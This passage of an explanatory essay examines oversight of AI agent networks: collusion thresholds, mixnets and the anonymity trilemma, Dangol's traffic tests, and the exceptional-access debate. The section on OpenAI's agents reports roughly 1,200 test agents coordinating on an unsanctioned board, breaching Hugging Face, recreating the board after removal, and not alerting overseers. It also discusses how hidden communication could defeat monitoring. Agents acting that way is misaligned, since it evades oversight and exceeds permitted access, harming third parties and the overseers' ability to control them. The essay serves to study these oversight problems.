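For 200,000 agents, this is about 86% if $p$ is one in 100,000, but only 2% if $p$ is one in ten million. Nobody knows the real value of $p$, so we can't estimate the risk from the size of the population alone. The agents also aren't independent, because most of them run on a few underlying models. The risk therefore depends more on how readily those models collude in these conditions than on how many copies are running. And a single attempt doesn't make a network, which needs many agents to find each other, stay in contact and achieve something together.

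Jenkins, in *Critical Mass*, offers a better way to think about the step from parts to whole. Jenkins's theoretical framework derives thresholds of population size, network density and communication bandwidth above which malicious coordination sustains itself. The change is abrupt, as in percolation, the study of how scattered links suddenly join up into one connected network. In the textbook case, where each agent has $c$ random contacts on average, the agents form only small clusters while $c$ is below 1. Above 1, one giant cluster appears, and in a large population the share $S$ of agents inside it satisfies

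$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

If contacts are random and average 1.5 per agent, the largest connected cluster contains about 58% of the population. With an average of 2, it contains about 80%. These shares are the same for 200,000 agents as for two million. Real contacts aren't random, and connected agents don't necessarily collude, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that the number of agents is a poor warning sign and that a modest increase in contact could matter a great deal.

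It also makes a better case for visibility than Moltbook's membership does. The communication graph records how densely agents are connected. If nobody can see any of that graph, nobody can tell whether agents are far below a threshold or close to it. An overseer might need only summary figures for this, such as the average number of contacts, without learning who talks to whom.

The author admits another weakness, that the thesis is easier to confirm than to refute. One verified case of agents coordinating through a private relay would strengthen it, while refuting it would require showing that nothing of the kind happens over a long period, across channels that few people can inspect. The author takes this as a reason for caution about the thesis, but the longer version still argues that a network becomes more likely the longer its parts remain available. However, if a confirming case would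 be easy to recognise, each month of searching without finding one is some evidence against the thesis, though weak if the searchers can't see the relevant channels.

### OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented case of unsanctioned coordination between agents took place inside a single company, OpenAI. In July 2026, during a difficult cybersecurity test of several models with reduced safeguards, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal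 team had seen agents using an earlier board in late May, but that the company opened a security incident only on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage.

A monitoring tool also raised an alert in between, on 27 June, and responders traced it to the test and the message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that after the outage, OpenAI cleared the board, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed work, but the agents had a new board two days later. The leaders handling the response hadn't understood the significance of the first board.

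The new board ran for eleven days before an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and shut the test down. By then, Hugging Face had announced the breach without knowing whose agents were behind it. Investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. An overseer who relies on agents to report each other may therefore not learn of a problem for a long time.

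None of this depended on encryption. The board was in a shared software store that OpenAI hosted, and the company controlled the agents, their machines and the logs. It had enough access to discover what was happening, and some of its staff saw parts of it. The case therefore shows the harm of failing to look, or to understand what one sees, much more than the harm of encrypted traffic. Banning mixnets or requiring agents to use readable channels would have made no difference.

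An ordinary communication graph might not have helped much either. When one agent writes to a shared store and another reads from it later, no message passes directly between them. A network observer would have seen many agents contacting a store they had permission to use. To connect the writer to the reader, an overseer would have had to examine the store's contents, its access records or the agents' own reasoning.

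Once someone discovered the link, its existence alone was a warning, because these agents were supposed to have no contact. Contact between agents of independent firms is normal, so an overseer needs some further sign that it is harmful. OpenAI says that communication between agents is "not problematic behavior on its own", since it trains and deploys agents that work together.

OpenAI has responded mainly by monitoring its own agents more closely. It is extending automated monitoring of their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check it. If the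 estimate is roughly right, the most useful place to monitor the agents was the endpoint, which OpenAI could still have seen even if the agents' metadata had been hidden from outsiders.

Supporters of wider visibility can also argue that the incident would have been harder to detect and investigate if the same events had been spread across a thousand owners. OpenAI had every record in one place and still missed the second board for eleven days. Wijk and colleagues later spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits analysing a large collection of messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. With a thousand owners, each would hold only a fragment of the records, and an investigator would first need to learn which owners to ask.

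The incident supplies some of the evidence missing from the private agent network argument. The agents found one another and organised themselves within hours, although nobody had designed them to. But conditions were unusually favourable. The agents shared a store and were working on the same test, and they had a common reason to look for help because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 93% of the tasks they discussed. Consumer agents with different owners, tools and jobs would probably have less to gain from one another. One company was also responsible throughout and could shut everything down, whereas the greatest danger in the argument comes from networks where no single party is in that position.

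### What researchers and funders want to be able to see

People who work on oversight generally don't ask for one authority that reads everything. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists research the foundation would like to fund, and it assumes that agents have many principals and that overseers see only part of what happens. The foundation wants ways to detect unwanted coordination from partial records of what agents say and do, "ideally using privacy-preserving tools". It argues that methods for overseeing single agents may not scale up to collusion and cascading failures, because these are properties of whole populations.

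Its other requests concern what happens after detection. They include tools that trace a failure back to particular agents, interactions or chains of delegation, and displays that let a human overseer explore a population of agents while it is running. It would also fund circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents can act, which could steady a volatile network. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list similar open problems, including monitoring, containment, attribution and the provenance of what agents produce.

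Detection from partial records leaves room for metadata privacy. An overseer could look for suspicious prices, or for agents that change their behaviour at the same moment, and ask for more information only when something seems wrong. Tracing is harder to reconcile with metadata privacy. To follow a task across several firms' agents, an investigator needs persistent identifiers, or at least records that can be joined later. Unlinkability removes those identifiers, and deniability weakens the records. If a network had both properties, an overseer might still discover that agents had colluded but would struggle to show whose agents they were.

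## What a mixnet hides, from whom, and at what cost

How much metadata privacy would hinder an overseer depends on the technology that provides it. The mixnet is the oldest and best-studied candidate. Chaum (1981) proposed it in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* to solve "the traffic analysis problem" of keeping secret who writes to whom, and when. An earlier solution required all users to trust one central authority, but Chaum's system would keep its users' secrets as long as at least one of its operators was honest.

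### One mix and four messages

Suppose four agents each send one message through a mix, the central server in Chaum's design. One of them, the planner, needs a driving route. It encrypts its request with the vendor's public key, so only the vendor can read it. It then adds the vendor's address and some random bits, and encrypts everything again with the mix's public key. An observer near the planner sees an unreadable message go to the mix but can't tell where it will go next.

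The mix waits until it has all four items. It uses its private key to remove the outer layer of each, discards the random bits, and finds an address and a message that is still encrypted. It sorts the four results alphabetically by their encrypted text and sends them out together. Someone who watches everything that enters and leaves sees four senders and four receivers but can't match them, so a guess about who wrote to the vendor has a one in four chance of being right.

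This only works with some precautions. Without the random bits, an observer could re-encrypt each outgoing item with the mix's public key and look for a match among the incoming ones. All items must have the same length, or an observer could match a long incoming item to a long outgoing one. The mix must also discard duplicates, or an observer could submit a copy of the planner's item and see which output appears twice.

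Researchers often measure the observer's uncertainty as entropy. If the observer thinks that output $i$ is the planner's message with probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Four equally likely output messages give 2 bits of entropy. *Evaluation Techniques for Mix Networks*, Ben Guirat's 2024 doctoral thesis, gives the example of 8 bits, which is equivalent to hiding among 256 messages. Each further bit doubles that number. But if the observer had sent three of the four messages itself, it would recognise them on the way out, and the entropy would be zero. A mix can therefore protect the planner only if other people use it too.

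The operator of a single mix can see who wrote to whom, so Chaum proposed sending messages through a series of mixes. The planner adds a layer of encryption for each mix. Each mix removes one layer, and its operator can see only where the item came from and where it goes next. If the operators of two out of three mixes pool their records, the shuffle at the third still leaves them with a one-in-four guess.

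An observer could also notice over several weeks that the vendor tends to receive something whenever the planner sends something. To prevent this, Chaum proposed cover traffic, in which every participant submits the same number of items to every batch, adding dummies where needed. For participants who might find this too burdensome, he suggested sending a random number of dummies instead, which reduces traffic but may allow some statistical attacks.

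### More servers and shorter waits

If every message passes through the same series of servers, the slowest server limits the whole system's speed. Later designs spread the traffic over many servers, so each message mixes with only some of the others. *Provable Mixing Properties of Parallel Mixnets Revisited* (Ingo, Druschel and Garg, 2026) describes how an observer would follow a message through such a network. At each server, the observer adds up the probabilities that each incoming message is the target and divides the total equally among the outgoing messages.

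Suppose eight messages enter two servers, four at each, and the planner's message goes to server A. After the first shuffle, each of A's four outputs has a 1/4 chance of being the planner's. Suppose each server also handles four messages in the second round. If two of A's outputs go to each server, all eight messages end up with a 1/8 chance, the same as if one server had shuffled them all together. But senders choose their routes at random, so the split may be uneven. If three of A's outputs go to one server and one to the other, four messages end up with a 3/16 chance and the other four with 1/16. Further rounds tend to even out such differences.

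Ingo and colleagues proved a minimum level of protection for this kind of network and checked their main results by computer. Except with a small probability $\delta$, the observer's odds on any two outputs satisfy

$$p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_2.$$

In the uneven example, one set of outputs is three times as likely as the other, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Ideally, $\varepsilon$ would be around 1 or less and $\delta$ no more than about one in a million. More messages and more rounds improve the guarantee, and no dummy messages are needed. However, the proof does not account for what the observer already knows about who is likely to write to whom. That could matter a good deal for agents, since their public cards describe what they do.

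According to the University of Waterloo course slides *Privacy in Communication* (2025), mixnets of the 1990s took hours to deliver a message, and Atom, a 2017 design, needed 28 minutes to mix a million messages on 1,024 servers. *The Loopix Anonymity System* (2017) cut the delay to seconds by no longer mixing messages in batches. In Loopix, the sender picks a random delay for each mix on the route, and the mix forwards the message when that time is up. The delays follow an exponential distribution, so a message that has already waited is no more likely to leave next than one that has just arrived. If a mix holds ten messages and one leaves, an observer has to treat all ten as equally likely to be the one that left.

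Nym is based on Loopix. *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (Constantinides, Rahimi and Nonis, 2026) describes a route through an entry gateway, three layers of mixes and an exit gateway. All packets are the same size, each takes its own route, and each mix holds a packet for 50 milliseconds on average. The client sends a packet every 20 milliseconds on average, using a dummy if it has no message waiting, and a separate stream adds another dummy about every 200 milliseconds.

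A client therefore sends about 55 packets a second whether it is busy or idle. At roughly two kilobytes each, an agent that stays connected sends almost 10 gigabytes a day. Real messages can use at most 50 of those packets a second, or about 0.1 megabytes a second, which is close to the speed Nym measured in its May test.

Cover traffic should prevent an outsider from telling when a client is really communicating. *SoK*, Sasy and Goldberg's survey of 31 systems, treats this as a stronger goal than hiding who is paired with whom. Under the weaker goal, an observer can still see which users are active and how many conversations are going on. Mixing can achieve the weaker goal, which is enough to hide the communication graph, but the stronger goal requires cover traffic.

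Researchers disagree about how much protection Loopix gave up for speed. *Quantifying Mix Network Privacy Erosion with Generative Models* (2025) compared mixing strategies at a single server and found that continuous mixing gave less privacy than every batch method it tested. Ben Guirat cites earlier work in which continuous and batch mixing were about equal. According to *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator* (2021), companies have also made different choices, with Elixxir shuffling messages in batches and Nym delaying each packet separately.

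Dishonest operators are a further risk. If an adversary runs a tenth of the mixes in each of three layers and clients choose routes at random, one packet in a thousand ($0.1^3$) will pass only through the adversary's mixes. In Nym, the adversary could then link the packet's entry gateway to its exit gateway, but would still have to work out which of the entry gateway's clients had sent it.

### Two faster alternatives

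Onion routing was invented to let people browse the web privately without waiting hours for a page. Tor, the main onion-routing network, has millions of daily users. A Tor client sets up a circuit through three relays and wraps its messages in layers of encryption, much as in a mixnet. But the relays forward everything immediately, and a client's messages all follow the same circuit. This usually keeps the delay below a second but preserves the timing of the traffic, so someone who can see both ends of a circuit can match the traffic entering it with the traffic leaving it.

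In an example from the Waterloo slides, a Tor user in Germany visits a German website that uses the same internet provider. The provider can see the traffic enter and leave Tor, even if it crosses several other countries on the way. Mixnets aim to withstand an observer who can see every link in the network. Ben Guirat reports that Paul Syverson, one of the inventors of onion routing, objects that such an observer is unrealistically powerful, because it can watch every link, and also oddly weak, because it can't delay a message.

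For agents, though, the observer doesn't have to be global. Because a few hosting companies front so many agent servers, one company may well host an agent and also front the server the agent contacts. It would then be in the same position as the German internet provider.

Oblivious HTTP separates a client's identity from the content of its requests, but this protects the client only if the two companies that handle each request don't share their records. The standard is meant for occasional, unrelated requests. An agent's workflow usually consists of frequent requests that an observer could link together, which the standard warns against.

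In Dangol's live test of Oblivious HTTP, padding and pacing the messages reduced the classifier's accuracy from 65% to 52%. Adding cover traffic and fresh identifiers reduced it to 30%, where chance was 17%, but used about 13 times as much data and took about 11 times as long. The classifier still beat chance because of tiny timing differences, which Dangol attributes to running every part of the test on one computer. Without the timing data, it did no better than chance.

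### Why a fast, cheap and strongly anonymous network is impossible

*Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2017) proved that a network can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, low latency and low bandwidth overhead. Strong anonymity means that an observer who watches the whole network and has narrowed the sender down to two users has only a negligible advantage over a coin toss in guessing which one it was.

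The simplest form of the result uses two quantities. Let $\ell$ be the number of rounds that a message may spend in the network, and let $p$ be the probability that a user sends a packet, real or dummy, in any given round. Strong anonymity is impossible if

$$\ell p < 1.$$

Suppose the observer suspects that either the planner or one other agent sent the message. While the message is in transit, the other agent sends $\ell p$ packets on average. If $\ell p$ is small, the other agent has probably sent nothing that could be the message, and the observer can rule that agent out.

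If each agent has a real message to send in one round out of 100 and sends no dummies, the network must be able to hold a message for at least 100 rounds. For the network to deliver messages within five rounds, each agent must send a packet in at least one round out of five, so at least 19 out of every 20 packets will be dummies. Meeting these minimum requirements doesn't guarantee anonymity.

The original proof left out systems whose users coordinate their dummy messages in advance. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma*, showed that coordination helps but doesn't remove the limit. They also found that if an adversary controls even one server, the delay has to grow with the level of security required, rather than stay at a fixed number of rounds. A system can still be both fast and strongly anonymous if every user sends a packet for every message that anyone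 else sends, but this uses an enormous amount of bandwidth.

Ingo and colleagues call the 2017 limit "quite loose" because it is orders of magnitude away from the anonymity measured in simulations of mixnets. The two results are compatible because Das and colleagues proved an upper bound on the anonymity a network can provide for a given overhead, while Ingo and colleagues proved a lower bound for one particular design. That design sends no dummy messages and uses more rounds of mixing instead.

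Busy networks can hide messages with less delay. *Anonymity Trilemma*, a Purdue University web page about the research, explains that if a million messages arrive within a millisecond, delaying each by at most a millisecond can hide them well, but if only a few arrive each second, even a one-second delay may not be enough. If many agents used a mixnet, their traffic could therefore help it hide everyone's messages with less delay.

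### What hiding costs on A2A traffic

Dangol measured these costs with A2A software. The test used a fixed set of workflows in six classes and gave each message the size and timing of a real A2A exchange over one of four routes. A classifier then tried to identify each workflow's class, which random guessing would get right 17% of the time.

| Route | Time per workflow | Class identified | With fresh identifiers |
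|---|---|---|---|
| Direct web connection | 0.26 s | 99% | 92% |
| Tor | 5.89 s | 98% | 65% |
| Nym | 8.26 s | 97% | 73% |
| Padding and pacing, no anonymity network | 1.62 s | 100% | 32% |

Nym took 32 times as long as a direct connection and barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. The classifier was observing traffic at the application's edge, where messages enter or leave the mixnet, so this result doesn't mean the mixnet failed. Nym cuts each message into equal-sized packets and mixes them, and the far end reassembles the message. Anyone who handles the reassembled messages can see their number, size and order, because the mixnet changes only their timing.

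This observer might be the destination agent, a compromised orchestrator or the exit of a tunnel. Dangol rates mixnets as strong against an observer inside the network, but this test didn't measure that. The test shows that agents also need padding in the application to hide the type of task from the parties that handle their messages.

Dangol also looked for an effective defence that used less bandwidth, but didn't find one. Rounding message sizes up to a few standard lengths used 1.5 times the original bandwidth, and the classifier was still right 99% of the time. Bursts of dummy messages did little better. Padding and pacing with fresh identifiers took about five times the bandwidth and left the classifier above chance. Reducing the classifier to chance takes 16 times the bandwidth because every workflow has to look the same, so a short job must send as much as a long one.

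These defences also stay weak until nearly every agent adopts them, as Dangol's simulation showed, partly because a workflow that involves four agents is fully protected only if all four have adopted them. If agents adopt independently, 50% adoption fully protects about 6% of such workflows, and 75% adoption protects about 32%. At 90% adoption, about a third would still be at least partly exposed.

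### Will the cost keep agents away?

Dangol says that "no interactive workflow can bear" Nym's delay. If so, few agents will use a mixnet, and overseers may have little to worry about. Nym advises using its faster tunnel for most agent work, which suggests that it doesn't expect many agents to use full mixing.

However, many agent tasks aren't interactive in this sense. A2A lets an agent hand over a job and collect the result later, and an extra eight seconds adds less than 3% to a five-minute job. Even people seem able to tolerate some delay. In *Are we collaborative yet?*, Davitt, Ristea and Murdoch (2026) varied the delay while participants worked through a text-based quiz with a simulated partner. They concluded that mixnet operators can choose delays that keep most kinds of real-time communication usable. Sasy and Goldberg consider up to ten seconds acceptable for a message between people.

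The delay may also shrink. Nym's three mixes together hold a packet for only about 0.15 seconds on average, so much of the eight seconds probably comes from the number of exchanges in a workflow or from delays other than mixing. Developers could reduce both. Ben Guirat also found that combining traffic that must arrive quickly with traffic that can wait in one mixnet can increase anonymity and reduce delays.

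A mixnet is least suitable for agents competing on speed. In Dangol's front-running test, a scarce slot went to whoever asked first. An agent that sent its request through Nym would hide its plans from the front-runner, but the added delay might lose it the slot to an ordinary competitor with a direct connection. The delay wouldn't matter in a sealed-bid auction with a deadline a week away.

An eight-second delay probably wouldn't matter to a cartel. In the simulated market, one agent needed only a short message to propose a common price for the next round. Two sellers who set prices daily could easily wait that long for such a message, and covering it with dummy messages would use little bandwidth. The delay and extra traffic are more likely to deter agents with large files to move or urgent work to do, so overseers shouldn't count on them to prevent collusion.

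### Who can still watch

If an agent uses a mixnet like Nym, what someone can see depends on where they are along the route.

| Observer | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The sending agent's deployer | All of the agent's messages in plain text | What happens on the receiver's side |
| The sender's internet provider | A steady flow of packets to a gateway | The receiver, or which packets are real |
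| Entry gateway | Which client is connected | The receiver |
| Any one mix | The servers just before and after it | The sender and receiver |
| Exit gateway | Where to deliver the message | The sender |
| The receiving agent's owner | The message in plain text, and the sender's identity if it logs in | The sender's network location |

A deployer can record its agent's messages before the mixnet client encrypts them, so the mixnet doesn't hide them from the deployer or from a regulator with the power to demand its logs. The receiver's logs may be just as useful, since A2A's usual login methods identify the client even when its messages arrive through a mixnet. If the receiver wants to report abuse by a sender who hasn't logged in, it needs additional cryptography to prove who sent the message.

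Only overseers who rely on the network or its relays lose information. Police who tap a cable or seize a single mix, for example, will learn very little about who is talking to whom. If the mixnet hides only the pairings, an outside overseer may still be able to gather some statistics. An overseer who counted 10,000 active agents and 7,500 two-agent conversations would know that each agent had 1.5 conversations on average. That average could serve as a rough warning that the agents were becoming densely connected. Cover traffic would hide these numbers as well.

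Giving an overseer the whole communication graph across all owners would directly violate Dangol's requirement that there be no central observer. The requirement is about adversaries, but Dangol assumes that nobody can be trusted with the full graph, which rules out an exception for a trustworthy regulator. That assumption is a judgement about institutions, and someone who trusts the regulator can reject it.

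Even then, the regulator couldn't get the graph from the mixnet, because no server in it has one. Chaum's paper does describe a way to trace individuals in a system where people use pseudonyms. The mixes could reveal which application belonged to a particular pseudonym, for example after its owner failed to pay a debt, without exposing anyone else, but only if every mix cooperated. This would fit the requirement, which allows several independent parties to reconstruct contacts together. It could help an investigator who already has a suspect, but not one who wants to search the whole graph for suspicious patterns.

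The regulator could instead require all owners to report their agents' contacts. This would leave the mixnet unchanged, but the combined reports would form the kind of central record that the privacy requirement is meant to prevent. The reports would also be least reliable where the regulator needs them most. Each contact has two ends, so if owners independently left out 10% of their contacts, only 1% would be missing from both sides' reports. But two sellers who are fixing prices would both leave out the same contact, and no mixnet operator could supply the missing record.

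## What the dispute over government access to encrypted communications shows

A central record of agents' contacts would be safe only if it stayed with its intended overseers. Governments have argued for more than thirty years that they can build access with this limit into telephone calls and encrypted messages, but most computer-security specialists who have written about it disagree. A built-in way for authorities to obtain otherwise encrypted communications is usually called exceptional access. With similar access to phone networks and phone records, intruders have broken in and officials have gone beyond what the law allowed.

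### From telephone switches to the Clipper chip

In the early 1990s, American phone companies were installing digital switches, and the FBI feared it would lose the ability to tap a line. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994. The law requires carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them, along with the numbers dialled, to an agency that has a court order. An employee of the carrier must activate each tap made at the carrier's switches, so the police can't start one themselves. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary network.

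CALEA largely left encryption alone. It requires a carrier to decrypt a call only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The Clinton administration tried to deal with encryption separately through the Clipper chip, a voluntary standard for encrypted phones announced in 1993. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short data field from which anyone with both halves could recover the key to that call.

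In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the check on this field was too weak to stop users from substituting a false one, which would have let them use the government's encryption without giving the government access. Few customers outside government bought the phones anyway, and the scheme was abandoned within a few years. Clipper is poor evidence on whether thieves would have obtained the keys, because so few calls used it that thieves had little to gain. It is better evidence that people will choose an unmonitored product when they can.

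### The case against exceptional access

Phones and messaging apps began to use strong encryption by default in the 2010s, and the American and British governments renewed their demands. Fifteen security specialists, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2015), answered them in *Keys Under Doormats*. Many of the same people returned to the subject in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), which criticised plans to scan messages on users' own devices. Their case rests on four premises:

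1. Exceptional access makes a secure system more complex, and complex systems have more flaws.
2. Whoever holds the means of access can read a great many people's messages, so attackers will concentrate on it.
3. Services operate in many countries, and a company that can give access to one government will face the same demand from others.
4. Once access exists, officials will find further uses for it, which is known as scope creep.

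If these premises are true, access will probably end up serving people or purposes it wasn't built for. That doesn't settle whether the harm would outweigh the benefit of solving more crimes. In reply to the tribunal ruling on Apple described below, a British government spokesperson argued that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". Abelson and colleagues would answer that the police can search one house without fitting a second lock to every house. Governments have also responded to each premise.

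### Complexity and the silent participant

Clipper illustrates the risk from complexity. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip, and an outsider found the flaw just over a year after its announcement. Abelson and colleagues add that modern services delete the key to each conversation soon after using it, so a thief who later steals a key can't read old messages. A service that had to recover old messages for the police would need to keep those keys or copies of them.

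The best answer came from Levy and Robinson (2018), two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, they pointed out that a messaging company usually runs the directory that tells each phone which keys belong to whom. Under an official order, the company could silently add an investigator to a chat, and the sender's phone would then encrypt each message for one more recipient. Nobody would need to weaken the encryption or hold a master key, and the investigator would see only that conversation.

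Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among the 47 signatories of a 2019 open letter against the idea. They objected that the company would have to show users a false list of participants and suppress the warnings that normally appear when someone joins. They warned that users could no longer reliably know whom they were talking to, and that faults in the new software could affect people who were not under investigation. Levy replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

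Levy and Robinson did weaken the objection about complexity, at least for the cryptography, but their scheme required a directory that gives its users false information. Martin (2026) recalls in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the GCHQ officials themselves expected the details of any scheme to become public. They also argued that criminals wouldn't simply switch to another service when that happened.

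### Break-ins to wiretap systems

Governments respond to the concern that access keys would be a concentrated target for attackers by saying that companies, rather than the state, could hold the keys in guarded hardware. They point out that companies already protect the keys they use to sign software updates, whose theft would also be disastrous. Critics reply that a company signs updates fairly rarely but would have to use an access key for every police request, so more people and machines would need to be able to reach it.

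Attackers have broken into company-run wiretap systems at least twice. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders got into Vodafone Greece's switches in 2004 and turned on interception functions that the manufacturer had built in for police use. They listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, and nobody has established for certain who the intruders were.

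The larger case became public in October 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had reached the systems that American carriers use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed the main points in November. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several carriers, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests. The White House later put the number of American carriers affected at nine.

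CALEA's rule that an employee must switch on each tap restrained the police, but it didn't protect against someone who had taken over the carrier's network. Still, the wiretap systems may not have caused the Salt Typhoon breach. The official statement doesn't describe them as the way in, and hackers with such deep access could have stolen call records from a network without a wiretap system. The wiretap systems did add another kind of harm, because a foreign intelligence service that sees them may learn whom the FBI is investigating.

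The two known cases show that a legal restriction on who may use a system is not enough to keep intruders out. They are too few to establish how often such systems fail, because carriers in many countries run them every day and a government has good reasons to keep a breach secret. In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, then withdrew the ruling that November.

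### The order to Apple

Abelson and colleagues thought that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. Britain's dispute with Apple has tested that view more directly than any other case. It concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud data with keys held only on the user's devices. When the setting is off, Apple holds keys to much of the data and can comply with a warrant.

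British law lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but doesn't itself authorise surveillance. That help can include removing encryption that the company applied. The company may not disclose the notice without permission. In early 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice covering protected data worldwide. Apple then stopped offering that protection in Britain, and people there who hadn't already turned it on still can't.

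Americans objected to a British order that covered their data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. The *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office issued a new one the following month. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) says the new order covered only British users. Apple's first legal claim lapsed after what the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) calls a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

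The government had refused throughout to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected its argument that confirmation would damage national security, and stated that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri say that no court had ever confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes before. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. A full hearing should follow in the first half of 2027, and parts of it will probably be secret.

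Governments can address the worry about many jurisdictions by limiting each order to their own users and settling the rest by treaty. Britain and the United States already have an agreement that lets each request data directly from the other's companies and bars Britain from targeting Americans. The narrower order fits this approach, but Britain narrowed it only after pressure from an unusually powerful ally. A smaller country whose citizens were affected might not have been able to get the order narrowed. Once Apple had built access for British accounts, it could no longer tell another government that such access was technically impossible.

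Apple appears to have removed Advanced Data Protection in Britain instead of building a back door into it, so no thief is known to have exploited one. British users still lost protection, because those who keep ordinary iCloud accounts have to trust Apple to guard its keys, whether or not the police are interested in them.

### How far the permitted uses spread

Governments respond to concerns about scope creep by pointing to statutes, judges and warrants. Levy and Robinson accepted that authorities shouldn't have unlimited access and couldn't expect to get everything they wanted. These limits can work, but they also change. CALEA first applied to telephone companies and, eleven years later, to broadband as well.

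The Court of Justice of the European Union has both tightened and loosened the limits on retaining communications data. In 2014 it annulled the EU's data-retention law, which had required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for police use. Later rulings allowed governments to require general retention of traffic and location data to protect national security, but only targeted retention to fight serious crime. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a European Parliament briefing (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), describes a further ruling that allowed general retention of internet addresses to identify people who infringe copyright, on strict conditions that included new safeguards. The court thus extended a power it had reserved for grave threats to file sharing, at least for this kind of data.

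The EU also lets messaging services scan for child abuse material under a temporary regime, which it extended in July 2026 until 2028, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports. Two weeks earlier, Parliament had called for the regime to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). The European Commission has promised a plan on police access to encrypted data, and in September 2026 its Joint Research Centre published an assessment with Europol of how privacy technologies could affect law enforcement. None of these measures requires an end-to-end encrypted service to decrypt its users' messages.

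Secrecy makes scope creep harder to check, because an oversight body can't object to the growth of a power if nobody is allowed to tell it that the power is in use. Two members of the US Congress complained to the British tribunal that Apple had permission to brief the American vice-president and attorney general about the dispute, but not to brief Congress.

### Metadata as the substitute for content

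Investigators can often do without the words of a message if they know who sent it to whom. Landau (2020), in *Categorizing Uses of Communications Metadata*, describes how the NSA came to rely on this kind of information. In the late 1990s, the agency was losing its ability to listen because traffic was growing and encryption was spreading. By the mid-2000s it was mapping networks of contacts, which it often found more valuable than knowing what people said. Once phone records were digital, investigators could also run searches that no one could do by hand, such as finding groups of up to four people who talk only to one another.

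This gave opponents of exceptional access a constructive reply to the police. In *Don't Panic* (2016), a group convened by Harvard's Berkman Center argued that most metadata would have to stay unencrypted for networks to function, so investigators would keep a rich source of evidence even as they lost access to content. Officials used a similar distinction between content and metadata to reassure the public. After people learned in 2013 that the NSA was collecting their phone records, President Obama told them that "nobody is listening to your telephone calls".

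Metadata privacy would remove this substitute. If a mixnet hides the communication graph, an investigator without access to either endpoint has neither the content nor the contacts. Anyone who opposes exceptional access because police still have metadata therefore can't also support mixnets for everyone without offering some other source of evidence. The Stanford phone study also showed that the substitute was never as harmless as it sounded.

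The largest known test of bulk metadata collection is the NSA programme that Obama was defending. Donohue's *Bulk Metadata Collection* traces its legal basis to May 2006, when a secret court ordered Verizon to hand over the metadata of all its customers' calls. The court issued similar orders to the other major carriers and renewed the programme 34 times in seven years. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records relevant to an authorised investigation, but almost all of the records collected concerned people who were not under investigation.

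Analysts were supposed to start from a number that they had reasonable grounds to link to a foreign terrorist organisation. They could then look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and so on, in steps called hops. If everyone has $c$ contacts and none of them overlap, a search of $h$ hops reaches

$$c + c^2 + \dots + c^h$$

numbers. With 40 contacts each, three hops reach 65,640 numbers and two hops reach 1,640. The NSA limited searches to three hops in 2009, and Obama reduced this to two in 2014. But the simple formula understates what two hops can reach in practice. The Stanford team estimated about 25,000 people, and a single busy number, such as a bank's helpline, brings in everyone else who calls it.

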